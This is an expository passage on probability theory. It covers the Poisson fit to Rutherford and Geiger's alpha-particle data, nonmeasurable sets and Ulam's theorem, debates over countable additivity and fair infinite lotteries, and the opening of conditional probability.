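Rutherford and Geiger put a small disk coated with polonium in an evacuated tube with a zinc sulphide screen at one end. The screen flashed when a particle struck it. An observer, working three to five minutes at a time, watched about one square millimetre of the screen through a microscope and closed a switch at each flash, marking a moving paper tape. Counting took five days, and the experimenters moved the disk closer to the screen every day to keep the average steady as the polonium decayed. They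 then divided the tape into 2,608 intervals of 7.5 seconds and counted 10,097 particles, an average of 3.87 per interval.

Harry Bateman worked out the weights on the assumption that the chance of a hit in any very short time is proportional to its length and is the same whenever it falls and whatever came before. For n + 1 particles to have arrived by a slightly later moment, either n + 1 had already arrived and none came since, or n had arrived and one more came. This gives one equation for each n, and Bateman solved them in turn, beginning with n = 0. If m is the average number per interval, the weight of n particles is

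mⁿ × e⁻ᵐ / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is 1 × 2 × … × n (with 0! = 1). These are the Poisson weights. They add up to 1 because the sum of all the terms mⁿ/n! is eᵐ.

Independent trials give almost the same numbers as Bateman's formula. If an interval is divided into 1,000 slices and each slice is an independent trial with a 0.00387 chance of a hit, then by multiplication the probability of no hit is 0.99613 to the power 1,000, or about 0.0207. Bateman's formula gives 0.0208, and the difference shrinks toward zero as the slices get thinner.

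Multiplying each weight by 2,608 gives the expected number of intervals.

| Particles | Weight | Expected intervals | Observed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 54.3 | 57 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 210.3 | 203 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 407.1 | 383 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 525.3 | 525 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 508.4 | 532 |
| 5 | 0.151 | 393.7 | 408 |
| 6 | 0.097 | 254.0 | 273 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 140.5 | 139 |
| 8 | 0.026 | 68.0 | 45 |
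| 9 | 0.011 | 29.2 | 27 |
| 10 or more | 0.007 | 17.1 | 16 |

Rutherford and colleagues found theory and experiment "in excellent accord" but did not measure the agreement. Snow measured it in 1911, in *Note on the Paper by Prof. E. Rutherford, F.R.S., and H. Geiger*, with Karl Pearson's chi-square test. For each row, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds the results. Snow's total was 13.98, and chance alone would produce a larger one about 17% of the time. He called the fit fair. Feller, in *Observations Fitting the Poisson Distribution*, later also got 17%, although Snow expected 21 intervals in the last row and Feller expected 17.

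The row for eight particles, with 45 intervals where theory gives 68, contributes 7.78, more than half of Snow's total. For one row chosen in advance, a gap that large has a probability of roughly 1 in 200. With eleven rows, a gap this unlikely should appear in about one experiment in twenty, which is odd but not alarming. The gap is also the opposite of what the rival hypothesis predicts. If one emission set off others, particles would come in bursts and there would be more crowded intervals than theory gives, but the experiment had 88 intervals with eight or more particles against an expected 114.

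The experimenters reported that their main source of error was that the observer could miss flashes. The commentary *Poisson Distribution* notes that the table omits the order of the counts, so readers cannot use it to check whether the rate drifted over the five and a half hours of observation. It also reports that later experiments with automatic counters came even closer to the Poisson weights.

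### Where the weights come from

The axioms leave the weights entirely open. People usually get them from symmetry, data or a physical theory.

The weights for fair dice come from symmetry, meaning that no face differs from the others in a way that affects how the die lands. One has to judge which differences matter and, as the 21 combinations show, which list of outcomes to treat as symmetrical. A loaded die lacks this symmetry, so the natural approach is to roll it many times and use each face's share of the rolls as its weight, though a second series of rolls would give slightly different numbers.

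The weights for the alpha particles come from both theory and data. Bateman's assumption of a constant chance per instant determined the form of all the weights except for one number, the average m, which Rutherford and Geiger took from their counts. Bateman also calculated how far such an average is likely to be from the true value. For 10,097 particles this is about 1%, or 0.04 particles per interval.

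A good fit does not identify the mechanism. Feller applied the same formula to the flying bombs that hit the south of London in the Second World War. The area was divided into 576 squares of a quarter of a square kilometre each, and 537 bombs fell there. The formula predicts 226.7 squares with no hit, and there were 229. Bombs and polonium atoms are very different, but in both cases there were many independent opportunities for a hit, each with a small chance of producing one.

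### When only some sets are events

So far every set of outcomes has been an event. With a smaller event space, a single outcome may have no probability, as when an assistant reports only whether a hidden die shows an odd number. We can still build the measure from weights by putting them on blocks of outcomes, here the odd numbers and the even numbers. Döbler shows that every σ-field on a countable set consists of the unions of such blocks.

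1. Say that an event separates two outcomes if it contains one of them but not the other. Put two outcomes in the same block if no event separates them.
2. Each outcome belongs to exactly one block, and an event never cuts through a block. Every event is therefore a union of blocks.
3. Each block is itself an event. To see this, take an outcome a. For every outcome b outside its block, choose an event that contains a but not b. (If the separating event contains b instead, take its complement.) There are only countably many such b, so the intersection of all the chosen events is an event, and it is exactly the block of a.
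4. There are countably many blocks, so every union of blocks is an event too.

Countable additivity then makes the probability of each event the sum of the probabilities of its blocks. The proof needs a σ-field, not just a field. The finite and cofinite sets of whole numbers form a field in which each number is a block by itself, but the set of even numbers, which is a union of these blocks, is not an event.

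In Döbler's example of a financial market, each outcome is a complete scenario, and the only events are those determined by the final price of one stock. Each block contains all the scenarios that end in the same price. Someone may know the probability of every price without knowing the probability of any single scenario.

One can always assign probabilities to the single outcomes afterwards without changing those of the blocks. If a block is finite, its weight can be divided equally among its members. If it is infinite, one member can get half the weight, another a quarter, and so on. Döbler's main theorem, that any measure on a σ-field over a countable set extends to all subsets, follows immediately. He notes that it already followed from a harder result that Dietrich Bierlein published in the 1960s. Any other way of dividing a block's weight would also work, so the theorem guarantees that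 probabilities for the scenarios exist but gives no reason to believe any particular ones.

### Endless tossing, where every outcome weighs nothing

Adding weights no longer works when a fair coin is tossed forever. Each endless series of tosses, such as heads forever, has weight 0. If the set of all series were countable, their weights would have to add up to 1, so they could not all be 0. But the set is uncountable, because any list of series omits the one whose first toss differs from the first toss of series 1, whose second toss differs from the second toss of series 2, and so on.

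In any set of outcomes, at most countably many can have positive weight. At most 99 outcomes can have weight above 1/100, and in general fewer than n can have weight above 1/n. Every positive weight exceeds 1/n for some n, so we can list all the outcomes with positive weight by taking n = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

A measure can be partly discrete. Suppose someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed one, then tosses the chosen coin forever. The series "all heads" has weight 1/2 and every other series has weight 0. The other half of the probability doesn't belong to any single outcome, so summing weights can't recover it. Defining the full measure requires the extension theorem, which assigns probabilities to the sets in a σ-field but not necessarily to every set.

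### Vitali's set

In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali found a set of numbers that cannot be given a length. His argument is easiest to follow with a spinner that stops at a random point on a dial. Rotating a set of points around the dial should not change the probability that the spinner stops in it.

1. Put two points in the same group if the turn from one to the other is a fraction of a full turn, such as 1/3 or 5/8, with whole numbers above and below the line.
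2. Choose one point from each group, and let V be the set of chosen points.
3. For every fraction q from 0 up to but not including 1, let V turned by q be a copy of V. Each point on the dial lies in exactly one copy, because it is exactly one such turn away from the chosen point of its group.
4. There are countably many fractions, so countably many copies make up the whole dial, and they exclude one another.
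5. If V had a probability, every copy would have the same one, and together they would have to add up to 1. But infinitely many equal numbers add up to 0 or to infinity.

So V has no probability, for the same reason that the whole numbers cannot have equal weights, with the copies of V in place of the numbers.

The same argument applies to infinite series of fair coin tosses. Pruss (2014), in *How to make an infinite fair lottery out of infinitely many coin flips*, notes that reversing the result of any one toss leaves the probability of an event unchanged. Suppose we group together series that differ in only finitely many tosses, and choose one series from each group. Reversing finitely many tosses then takes the place of turning the dial, and since there are countably many ways to do it, the same contradiction follows.

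Reversing a toss changes probabilities when the coin is bent. Holroyd and Soo (2006), in *A Nonmeasurable Set from Coin Flips*, avoid this problem by using tosses that extend endlessly into both the past and the future, and by requiring only that shifting the whole series by one place leaves probabilities unchanged. They order all possible series so that every collection of them has a first member. For each series, they find the place that, taken as the origin, puts the series earliest in that order. This place is unique except for the countably many series that repeat themselves exactly. Every place must be equally probable, but there are infinitely many, so the probabilities cannot add up to 1.

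All these constructions use the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, stresses a 1970 theorem of Robert Solovay. Solovay showed that if we replace this axiom with a weaker one and assume that a certain very large infinite number exists, it is consistent that every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. So nobody can prove from the weaker axioms alone that a set like V exists.

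### Ulam's theorem

Vitali's argument assumes that rotating a set of directions doesn't change the probability that the spinner lands in it. Without that assumption, V can be included in the event space. Oxtoby (1971) explains in *Measure and Category* that any single set of real numbers can be given a measure in some extension of ordinary length. In 1930, Stanisław Ulam asked whether all sets can be given a measure at once, and his answer doesn't rely on symmetry.

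Ulam's theorem concerns sets of size ℵ₁ (aleph-one), the smallest uncountable size. A probability measure defined on every subset of such a set must give at least one outcome positive probability. To prove this, suppose instead that every outcome has probability 0.

1. Arrange the outcomes in an order in which each has only countably many before it. A set of size ℵ₁ always has such an order.
2. For each outcome y, label the outcomes before it with different whole numbers.
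3. For each outcome x and each whole number n, let F(x, n) be the set of all later outcomes y for which x has the label n. Picture these sets in a table with a column for each x and a row for each n.
4. Two sets in the same row exclude each other, because y never gives two outcomes the same label. So only countably many sets in each row can have positive probability.
5. There are countably many rows, so only countably many sets in the whole table have positive probability. But there are uncountably many columns, so in some column every set has probability 0.
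6. The sets in that column together contain every outcome after x. Countable additivity gives their union probability 0. The remaining outcomes, x and those before it, are countable and also have probability 0. The whole set then has probability 0 instead of 1.

The theorem also implies that every probability measure on all subsets of a set of size ℵ₁ is discrete, just as on a countable set. Subtracting from each event's probability the weights of the single outcomes in it leaves a measure that gives every single outcome 0. By the same proof, this measure is 0 everywhere, so the weights account for all of the original probability.

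Applying this to the spinner requires knowing how many points the dial has. The continuum hypothesis states that the real numbers have size ℵ₁, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. If the hypothesis is true, no countably additive measure can assign a probability to every subset of the dial and give each point probability 0. Oxtoby notes that a weaker assumption about the number of real numbers is enough, but that nobody had proved the result without some such assumption.

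Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that some sets have no probability. Li uses the example of a lamp that lights whenever the spinner stops in the first eighth of the dial to show the danger of leaving too many sets out of the event space. A person whose event space has only the four quarters as blocks can at best guess that the first quarter triggers the lamp, and half of the predicted flashes will not occur. But no one could test the guess that Vitali's set triggers it, because no measurement of where the spinner stopped would settle whether the point belongs to the set. Li concludes that a rational person may have no credence in such a proposition. Daniel Hoek holds that every set of points has a chance, even if chances then fail to treat all directions alike. By Ulam's theorem, anyone who holds this about a spinner with chance 0 of stopping at each point must reject the continuum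 hypothesis, and Li doubts that reflection on probability could settle a question in set theory.

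## Countable additivity and the fair lottery on the whole numbers

The proofs about Vitali's set and Ulam's theorem add up infinitely many probabilities, so they are only as secure as countable additivity. Kolmogorov defended that rule less firmly than his other axioms. He supported Axioms I to V by pointing to the frequencies of events in repeated trials, but he found it "almost impossible to elucidate" what Axiom VI means in experience. A description of an observable random process gives only a finite field, where the axiom holds automatically. Rutherford and Geiger's tape, for example, could hold only finitely many marks in 7.5 seconds, and the infinite list of possible counts came from Bateman's formula. Kolmogorov regarded infinite fields as idealized models, and he wrote that he limited himself "arbitrarily" to those that satisfy Axiom VI because this had proved expedient in many kinds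 of research.

Someone who finds a reasonable model that breaks the axiom can therefore ask why that model should be excluded. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who took probabilities to be personal degrees of belief, thought that picking a whole number at random, with no number favoured over any other, was such a model. John Norton writes in *The Infinite Lottery* that de Finetti did not mention a lottery himself. Later writers turned the example into a lottery, which Paul Bartha called the "de Finetti lottery" in 2004.

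### Six assumptions that cannot all hold

Wenmackers (2023), in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, traces the trouble to assumptions that look harmless one at a time:

1. The outcomes are the tickets 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.
2. For every n, "ticket n wins" is an event.
3. These events all have the same probability p.
4. Probabilities are real numbers and never negative.
5. The probability that some ticket wins is 1.
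6. By countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins is p + p + p + ….

A fair lottery on the whole numbers gives every ticket the same probability p. If p is one in a million, the first two million tickets have a total probability of 2, and any other positive p also gives a total above 1 after finitely many tickets. If p is 0, countable additivity makes the total 0. To keep the lottery, one has to give up countable additivity, real-valued probabilities or the total of 1. Some physicists give up the total of 1 and work with measures whose total is infinite.

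Anyone who keeps countable additivity must give up the assumption that every ticket is equally likely, and de Finetti objected to this. Under a countably additive measure, some finite stretch of tickets has more than 99% of the probability, so a person who knows only that somebody picked a whole number must be 99% sure that it lies below some particular limit. De Finetti saw no principled reason to forbid treating all the numbers alike. The philosopher Kevin Kelly noticed a similar effect in science. An investigator with countably additive beliefs must be 99% sure that, if a general law is false, the first counterexample will turn up within some fixed number of observations.

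De Finetti also thought it arbitrary to allow sums of infinitely many probabilities but only countably many. We clearly can't add uncountably many, since each point on a spinner's dial has probability 0 and the whole dial has probability 1. The philosopher Colin Howson called de Finetti's case "unanswerable", but this part of it has an answer. A countable sum is the limit of adding its terms one after another, and no such sequence of steps gets through an uncountable set. This makes stopping at countable sums less arbitrary, but it does not show that probabilities must be countably additive.

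The physicist Edwin Jaynes was a fierce critic of the fair lottery. He considered it absurd that infinitely many zeros could add up to one, and held that an infinite set has no probabilities until someone specifies a sequence of finite sets that leads to it. Many mathematicians object to dropping countable additivity for a more practical reason, since the strong law of large numbers and much of measure theory depend on it.

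### Limiting density

De Finetti's solution was to keep finite additivity and drop the rule for infinite sums. The lottery can then give each ticket probability 0 and the whole set of tickets probability 1. A natural choice for a set's probability is its limiting density, the value that the share of tickets from 1 to n belonging to the set approaches as n grows. This is 1/2 for the even numbers, 1/3 for the multiples of three and 0 for any finite set.

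Some sets, such as the numbers whose first digit is 1, have no limiting density. The share of these numbers is 1/9 up to 9, 11/19 up to 19, 1/9 again up to 99 and 111/199 up to 199, and it never settles. The sets that do have a density don't form a field. Let B contain the even numbers with an odd number of digits and the odd numbers with an even number of digits. Both B and the set of even numbers have density 1/2, but their intersection, the even numbers with an odd number of digits, has no density because its share keeps moving between about 0.45 and 0.045.

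De Finetti wanted every set to have a probability, so the limiting densities must be extended to sets that lack one. Kadane and O'Hagan (1995), in *Using Finitely Additive Probability*, worked out when probabilities on an arbitrary collection of sets extend to a finitely additive measure. The limiting densities extend to all sets of whole numbers in many ways, and these extensions can give the winning number any probability from 0 to 1 of starting with 1. One extension is based on a set's share of the stretches 10 to 19, 100 to 199, 1,000 to 1,999 and so on, where every number starts with 1. Another is based on its share of 20 to 99, 200 to 999 and so on, where no number does. Mixtures of the two give every probability in between. Both agree with limiting density wherever it exists, because a set with a limiting density makes up nearly that share of every late stretch. Lauwers (2009), in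 *The uniform distributions puzzle*, doubts that these extensions are of practical use, because no one can construct such a measure. Its existence depends on a form of the axiom of choice, as that of Vitali's set does.

It is also unclear how much a "uniform" measure should have to satisfy. Giving every ticket probability 0 does not settle the probability of an even number. If one counts in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …, with two odd numbers before each even one, the share of even numbers tends to 1/3. Schirokauer and Kadane (2006), in *Finitely Additive Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*, compare three stricter conditions:

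- The measure agrees with limiting density wherever that exists.
- Moving every number in a set up by one never changes the set's probability.
- For every m, the numbers that leave a given remainder on division by m have probability 1/m.

Any measure that meets one of these conditions also meets the ones below it, but not necessarily the ones above. The second condition makes odd and even numbers equally probable, because adding one to every odd number gives the even numbers. All three conditions use the order of the numbers, which isn't part of the bare idea of a fair draw.

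### Two tickets

Suppose Anna and Ben each draw a ticket from a separate lottery of this kind. Anna looks at hers and sees 3. Ben's number is higher unless he drew 1, 2 or 3, and the probability that he drew one of those is 0, so Anna is certain that his number is higher. She would be just as certain if she had seen a billion. If Ben looks at his own ticket instead, he becomes certain that Anna's number is higher, whatever he sees.

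Anna cannot be certain before she looks that Ben's number is higher, even though every number she could see would make her certain of it. Ben could reason in the same way about Anna's number, and they cannot both hold the higher one. The inference fails because the measure is not conglomerable. A measure is conglomerable if, whenever A has at least some probability given each of a set of mutually exclusive cases that cover every possibility, A also has at least that probability overall.

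Countable additivity guarantees this whenever the cases are countable and each has a positive probability. If B₁, B₂, … are the cases, then

P(A) = P(A given B₁) × P(B₁) + P(A given B₂) × P(B₂) + …

If every conditional probability is 1, the right side is P(B₁) + P(B₂) + …, which is 1. In the fair lottery each P(Bₙ) is 0, so the sum is 0 and says nothing about P(A). (The ratio formula is no help either when the case has probability 0. The argument assumes that the draws are independent, so that learning Anna's number leaves the probabilities for Ben's number as they were.)

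Norton regards the tempting inference as a fallacy. He arranges all pairs of numbers in an infinite square grid, with Anna's number giving the row and Ben's the column. Ben wins in all but finitely many cells of each row, and Anna wins in all but finitely many cells of each column. The grid is symmetrical about its diagonal, so it favours neither player. The inference fails because "very likely" is relative to a different row in each premise, but to the entire grid in the conclusion.

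This removes the contradiction, but Anna's position is still awkward. She knows that once she learns her own number, whatever it is, she will be certain that Ben's is higher, yet she should not be certain now. Pruss (2015), building on a point of Bartha's, extends the case to one person who receives a hundred tickets in turn. With each ticket the person is practically certain that the next will be higher, and so expects ninety-nine rises in a row. But if the tickets arrive in random order, the probability that they rise every time is only about 1 in 10¹⁵⁸.

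The same thing happens when the fairness of the lottery is in question. Suppose a coin toss decides between the fair lottery and a biased one in which ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ. Ticket 5 has probability 1/32 in the biased lottery and 0 in the fair one, so if it wins, the probability that the biased lottery was used rises to 1. The same is true of every other ticket. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the lottery is fair can therefore predict that the result will convince them it is biased, even if it is fair. Failures like these underlie the objections that people whose probabilities are only finitely additive may reach foregone conclusions or pay to avoid evidence. These objections bear on whether beliefs should obey countable additivity.

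### Infinitesimal probabilities

Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers keep the total of 1 and a form of infinite addition, but give up the requirement that probabilities be real numbers. In their theory each ticket has probability 1/α, where α is an infinite number that measures how many tickets there are. This probability is an infinitesimal, a number greater than 0 but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The real numbers contain no infinitesimals, but a larger system called the hyperreals does.

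Wenmackers explains the gain by looking at finite lotteries. With n tickets, each has probability 1/n, and these probabilities add up to 1 however large n is. A finitely additive measure gives each ticket the limit of 1/n, which is 0, so the probabilities of the single tickets add up to 0. The hyperreal number 1/α reflects how fast the probabilities shrank, so the special infinite sum used in the theory gives α × 1/α = 1. Every ticket that could win also has a positive probability, and the ratio formula works for single tickets. David Lewis took a similar view of chance, and thought that people who call such chances zero are rounding off an infinitesimal.

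The theory does not give a unique probability of drawing an even number. In a finite lottery with tickets numbered 1 to n, the share of even tickets is exactly 1/2 if n is even and 1/2 − 1/(2n) if n is odd. The probability in the infinite lottery is therefore either 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α), depending on whether we treat α as even or odd, and nothing about the lottery determines which. Rounding off the infinitesimal part always gives a finitely additive measure.

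Infinitesimals don't help Anna and Ben. When Anna sees 3, the probability that Ben has a higher number is 1 − 3/α, which is infinitely close to 1, and something similar holds for every number she can see. Before she looks, that probability is 1/2 − 1/(2α). In the two-lottery case, the observed ticket had probability 1/32 under bias and 1/α under fairness, so the likelihood ratio in favour of bias is still infinite. Alexander Pruss argued in 2014 that infinitesimals are too small for fair infinite lotteries, and this example suggests why.

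Timothy Williamson raised a different difficulty in 2007. Let x be the probability that a fair coin, tossed forever, always lands heads. For this to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and so must all the later ones. The later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Then x = x/2, so x must be 0 rather than a positive infinitesimal.

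A defender can reply that the later tosses are one fewer than all the tosses, so their probability of landing all heads is 2x. But suppose someone starts tossing another coin forever at the moment of the first coin's second toss. The new coin should have the same probability of landing all heads as the first coin's remaining tosses, which is 2x. It should also have the same probability as the first coin's full series, which is x, since the two series differ only in their starting time. The defender has to deny one of these claims. Wenmackers acknowledges that conflicts with symmetries, together with the ambiguity about α, keep the theory in dispute.

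### Can anyone build the machine?

If a fair lottery on the whole numbers were impossible, we might not need a theory of it. Norton (2017), in *How to build an infinite lottery machine*, therefore asks whether some physical device could choose a whole number without favouring any. He allows the device to belong to a world unlike ours, as long as its description is free of contradiction and the world has some regularities. The device may even perform a supertask, which means completing infinitely many actions in a finite time by doing each faster than the last.

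Ordinary random devices tend to favour small numbers. If one coin toss picks each binary digit of a number and another toss after each digit decides whether to stop, the number is almost certain to be less than 2¹⁰⁰. Norton examines the designs one by one. He doesn't take the lack of a countably additive uniform measure as proof that no better device exists, because finitely additive and infinitesimal measures are still available.

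- **An urn with infinitely many balls.** To mix them properly, balls from arbitrarily far away would have to reach the opening in a limited time. We have no reason to think that tumbling would do more than rearrange the balls locally.
- **A flea on a row of cells.** With 100 cells, the flea jumps on from the first cell with probability 99/100, from the second with probability 98/99, and so on. It stops in cell 10 with probability 91/100 × 1/91 = 1/100, and the other cells come out the same. As the number of cells goes to infinity, each of these jumping probabilities tends to 1, so the flea leaves every cell.
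- **A flea that wanders both ways.** Its position becomes more and more evenly spread with time, so one might speed up the jumps and complete infinitely many. But with probability 1 the flea never settles, and at the end it has no definite position.
- **A spinner that counts only when it stops at a fraction of a full turn.** There are countably many such positions, and one can number them. But the probability of stopping at any of them is 0.

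Casper Storm Hansen proposed a cleverer machine that runs a supertask backwards. At time 1/n, for every n from 2 upwards, a god receives an urn with n balls and throws one away at random. At time 1/2 a single ball is left, and at time 0 there were infinitely many. Every ball seems to have been treated alike. But there is no first god, so the instructions allow other histories, such as one in which nobody ever removes a ball. Hansen tried to exclude these histories by adding a rule for gods who receive the wrong number of balls. Norton objects that no god ever needs to use the rule, and an unused rule cannot affect what happens. If it could, a slightly different unused rule would ensure that only even-numbered balls were ever in the urn.

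Norton preferred an infinite array of coins, all tossed at once. A row of n heads followed only by tails stands for n, and the first row that stands for a number gives the result. Switching which side counts as heads on some of the coins in that row can turn any result into any other, so the machine favours none. He suggested that galaxies could serve as the coins, with heads for an even number of stars. He thought the probability that the machine gives any result at all was undefined, because one calculation gave 0 and another gave 1.

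Norton and Pruss (2017) explain in *Correction to John D. Norton "How to build an infinite lottery machine"* that the second calculation was wrong. Any given row has probability 0 of standing for a number, and there are only countably many rows, so the machine works with probability 0. The mistake was to infer that the entire row HTTTT… appears in the array because, for every N, its first N places appear somewhere with probability 1. An array whose rows are HTHHH…, HTTHH…, HTTTH… and so on contains every finite beginning of HTTTT… but not the full row. In *How to Build An Infinite Lottery Machine*, Norton calls this his greatest blunder in print. In *Yet another infinite lottery machine*, Pruss (2017) simplifies the design by supposing that each row happens to contain exactly one tail, which is also possible but has probability 0.

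In *How NOT to build an infinite lottery machine*, Norton later argued that every design based on ordinary random devices must fail. Such a device has a countably additive measure, and the machine assigns a set of the device's outcomes to each whole number. If those sets have probabilities, fairness requires them to be equal. Countable additivity then makes them all 0, so the machine produces a number with probability 0. The alternative is to use sets without probabilities, such as the rotated copies of Vitali's set. The spinner always stops in exactly one of these copies, and rotation ensures that none is favoured. But nobody has a rule for deciding which points belong to Vitali's set, so nobody can read the number the machine produces, even with a perfect measurement of where the spinner stopped.

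Norton argues that dropping countable additivity doesn't help, because a finitely additive measure gives these sets probabilities without specifying which points they contain. His conclusion depends on the assumption that no one can explicitly define a set without a probability. He admits that this has not been fully proved, though he would be surprised if it were false.

### A quantum machine

Norton's surviving design uses quantum mechanics. A particle with a definite momentum has a wave spread evenly over all of space. Norton divides a line into cells of equal length, places a detector in each, and numbers the cells outwards from the middle. When the detectors measure the particle's position, one registers it, and no cell is favoured because each contains an equal amount of the wave.

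This is simpler than the quantum machines of his earlier paper. One of those used an equal mixture of states with one photon, two photons, three photons and so on. Only finitely many of these states have energy below any given limit, so the photons would probably destroy the detector. Another used the energy levels of a hydrogen atom, which are bounded. But the slightest disturbance would knock the electron loose, and since the higher orbits grow without bound, the atom would have to be the only one in the universe.

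In quantum theory, the Born rule gives the probability of finding a particle in a region as that region's share of the total wave. The spread-out wave has an infinite total, so no cell has a positive share. Norton accepts that the standard formalism excludes such a state, and he reports the philosopher John Earman's concern that quantum theory probably rules it out. He still thinks it reasonable to extend the theory and speak of equal chances that are not probabilities. The machine therefore provides an even choice by starting from a state that already contains one, and in their correction Norton and Pruss concede that its basic process already chooses among infinitely many outcomes.

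### Relabelling the tickets

Norton thinks de Finetti did not go far enough, because a fair lottery violates finite additivity as well. Norton's argument depends on label independence, which says that the chances in a fair lottery stay the same however one rearranges the numbers on the tickets. Likewise, if someone rearranges the six numbers on a fair die, the chance of an even number is still 1/2.

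Relabelling the numbers in an infinite lottery can map a set onto a proper subset of itself, which is impossible with the faces of a die. Norton and Parker (2021) illustrate this in *An Infinite Lottery Paradox* with the even numbers and the multiples of four.

1. Switch 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and so on. The odd numbers trade places with the even ones, so the two sets have the same chance, c.
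2. Now relabel ticket 2 as 4, ticket 4 as 8, ticket 6 as 12 and so on. The odd tickets 1, 3, 5, 7, … take the remaining labels 1, 2, 3, 5, …, so every label is used exactly once. The tickets that had even labels now have the multiples of four, so the multiples of four also have chance c.
3. Switch 2 with 4, 6 with 8, 10 with 12 and so on. The multiples of four trade places with 2, 6, 10, …, which therefore have chance c as well.
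4. The even numbers are made up of the multiples of four and the numbers 2, 6, 10, …, which exclude each other. If chances add, c = c + c, so c is 0.
5. Every ticket is odd or even, so the chance that any ticket wins is c + c = 0. But some ticket is certain to win.

Finite additivity is enough to produce this contradiction. Pruss (2020) notes in *Label independence and lotteries* that, in ordinary probability theory, the contradiction arises if even one infinite set of tickets that leaves out infinitely many others has a probability.

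Norton concludes that the chances are not probabilities, and in *Infinite Lottery Machines* he works out what they are instead. All sets of n tickets have the same chance, Vₙ. All sets that leave out exactly n tickets have the chance V₋ₙ. All infinite sets that leave out infinitely many tickets have the same chance, V∞, which he reads as "as likely as not".

| | Ticket 7 | Multiples of four | Even numbers | Any ticket but 7 |
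|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting density | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Infinitesimals | 1/α | 1/4, or infinitesimally less | 1/2, or infinitesimally less | 1 − 1/α |
| Norton's chances | V₁ | V∞ | V∞ | V₋₁ |

These chances lead to strange predictions. A power of ten is as likely as a number that isn't one. In a series of draws, getting exactly n even numbers has the same chance as getting exactly n multiples of ten, for every n, so Norton's theory gives no reason to expect even numbers half the time or multiples of ten a tenth of the time. A hundred draws are also more likely to all give the same number than to all give numbers below a trillion, because the first can happen in infinitely many ways and the second in only finitely many.

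Bartha would rather give up label independence than additivity, as would Wenmackers and Horsten. They consider a lottery fair if each individual ticket has the same probability. Norton replies that this changes the problem. He argues that we must choose an order for the tickets to give the even numbers probability 1/2 and the multiples of four probability 1/4, and that a different order would reverse some of the results. Wenmackers answers that Norton's demand for label independence excludes every probability measure from the start, and that probabilities on infinite sets generally depend on some choice of limit, even where nobody sees a paradox.

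Norton's own quantum machine gives her side some support. Shifting the whole line by one cell moves the even cells onto the odd ones, and the spread-out wave looks the same. No shift moves the even cells onto the set of every fourth cell. A measure required only to be unchanged by these shifts gives that set a total probability of 1/4, as in the second of Schirokauer and Kadane's conditions. Norton can reply that the chances depend only on the amount of wave in each set of cells, which is infinite in both cases. But the layout of the cells is as physical as the wave, so the claim that it has no bearing on the chances needs an argument.

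### Parker's comparisons

Matthew Parker keeps label independence and a form of additivity by questioning an assumption that Norton shares with his opponents. *Comparative infinite lottery logic* (2020) traces Norton's result to the assumption that each set of tickets has its own chance, a value that relabelling cannot change. Parker's theory instead has only the relation "at most as likely as" between two sets, and label independence means that relabelling both sets preserves the relation.

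The even numbers can now be more likely than the multiples of four. Step 2 of Norton's argument relabels the even numbers as multiples of four, but it also relabels the multiples of four as multiples of eight. This turns "even numbers are more likely than multiples of four" into "multiples of four are more likely than multiples of eight", which is true in Parker's theory. When sets had values, step 2 gave the even numbers and the multiples of four the same value c, but it cannot do this without values.

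Parker supports this with a choice between two bets at the same price, one on an even number and one on a multiple of four. The even bet wins whenever the other does, and also on 2, 6, 10 and so on, so it would be irrational to prefer the other. Norton assigns the two bets equal chances, which gives no reason to choose the even bet. However, Parker's theory cannot compare infinite sets with no ticket in common. It does not imply that odd is as likely as even, which is the first thing most people would say about a fair lottery, and it cannot guide a choice between a bet on the odd numbers and a bet on the powers of ten.

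Norton considers Parker's theory viable and thinks the choice depends on whether the extra comparisons are worth the gaps. Norton and Parker leave the question open in their joint paper. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (2022), by contrast, argues that no fair infinite lottery is coherent. It starts from a weak version of regularity, roughly the principle that what is possible deserves more confidence than what is impossible.

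### Whether the lottery tests real chances

Norton asks his students whether we should take these unfamiliar chances seriously if the machine is so hard to build. For physical chances, there is a good case for saying no. The surviving design requires infinitely many detectors and a state that standard quantum theory excludes. A real row of detectors would be finite, with infinitely many cells beyond its end, so the particle would almost certainly turn up outside it and experimenters would record nothing, run after run. This fits Kolmogorov's remark that observable processes yield only finite fields. The lottery is therefore not a known physical process whose chances break Axiom VI. Norton and Parker also say that their word "chance" need not mean an objective physical chance.

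Norton's best reply comes from cosmology. In some models of the early universe, inflation never stops everywhere and produces infinitely many "pocket universes". To work out how probable a universe like ours is, physicists must then spread probability over an infinite collection with no preferred order, and their answers depend on the order in which they count. Alan Guth and Norton both conclude that no probabilities describe a fair choice here. Wenmackers thinks that physicists could still use other mathematical theories if they state which limit they are taking. Parker says that his own logic helps no more than Norton's, because we have no well-motivated way to compare infinite sets that don't overlap. But physicists use the lottery in these models to reason about which pocket universe is ours, and nobody claims to have observed a process that draws one.

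De Finetti's argument about credences requires only a person who knows that a whole number has been picked but has no idea how. Such a person can exist even if no physical process is equally likely to pick every number. Whether they must be 99% sure that the number lies below some limit is a question about what it is reasonable to believe.

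## Conditional probability: the ratio formula and its gaps

When Anna looked at her lottery ticket and saw 3, she had learned something that had probability 0, and the ratio formula could not give her new probabilities. The formula is

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Kolmogorov defined the conditional probability of A given B as P(A ∩ B)/P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero. For a discrete measure, this means deleting every outcome outside B and rescaling the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

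Suppose someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed coin and tosses the chosen coin twice. The two-headed coin can only give HH, with weight 4/8. The fair coin gives HH, HT, TH and TT, with weight 1/8 each. If both tosses land heads, only the two HH outcomes remain, with weights 4/8 and 1/8. The probability that the coin is two-headed is then 4/8 divided by 5/8, or 4/5.

### Bayes' theorem

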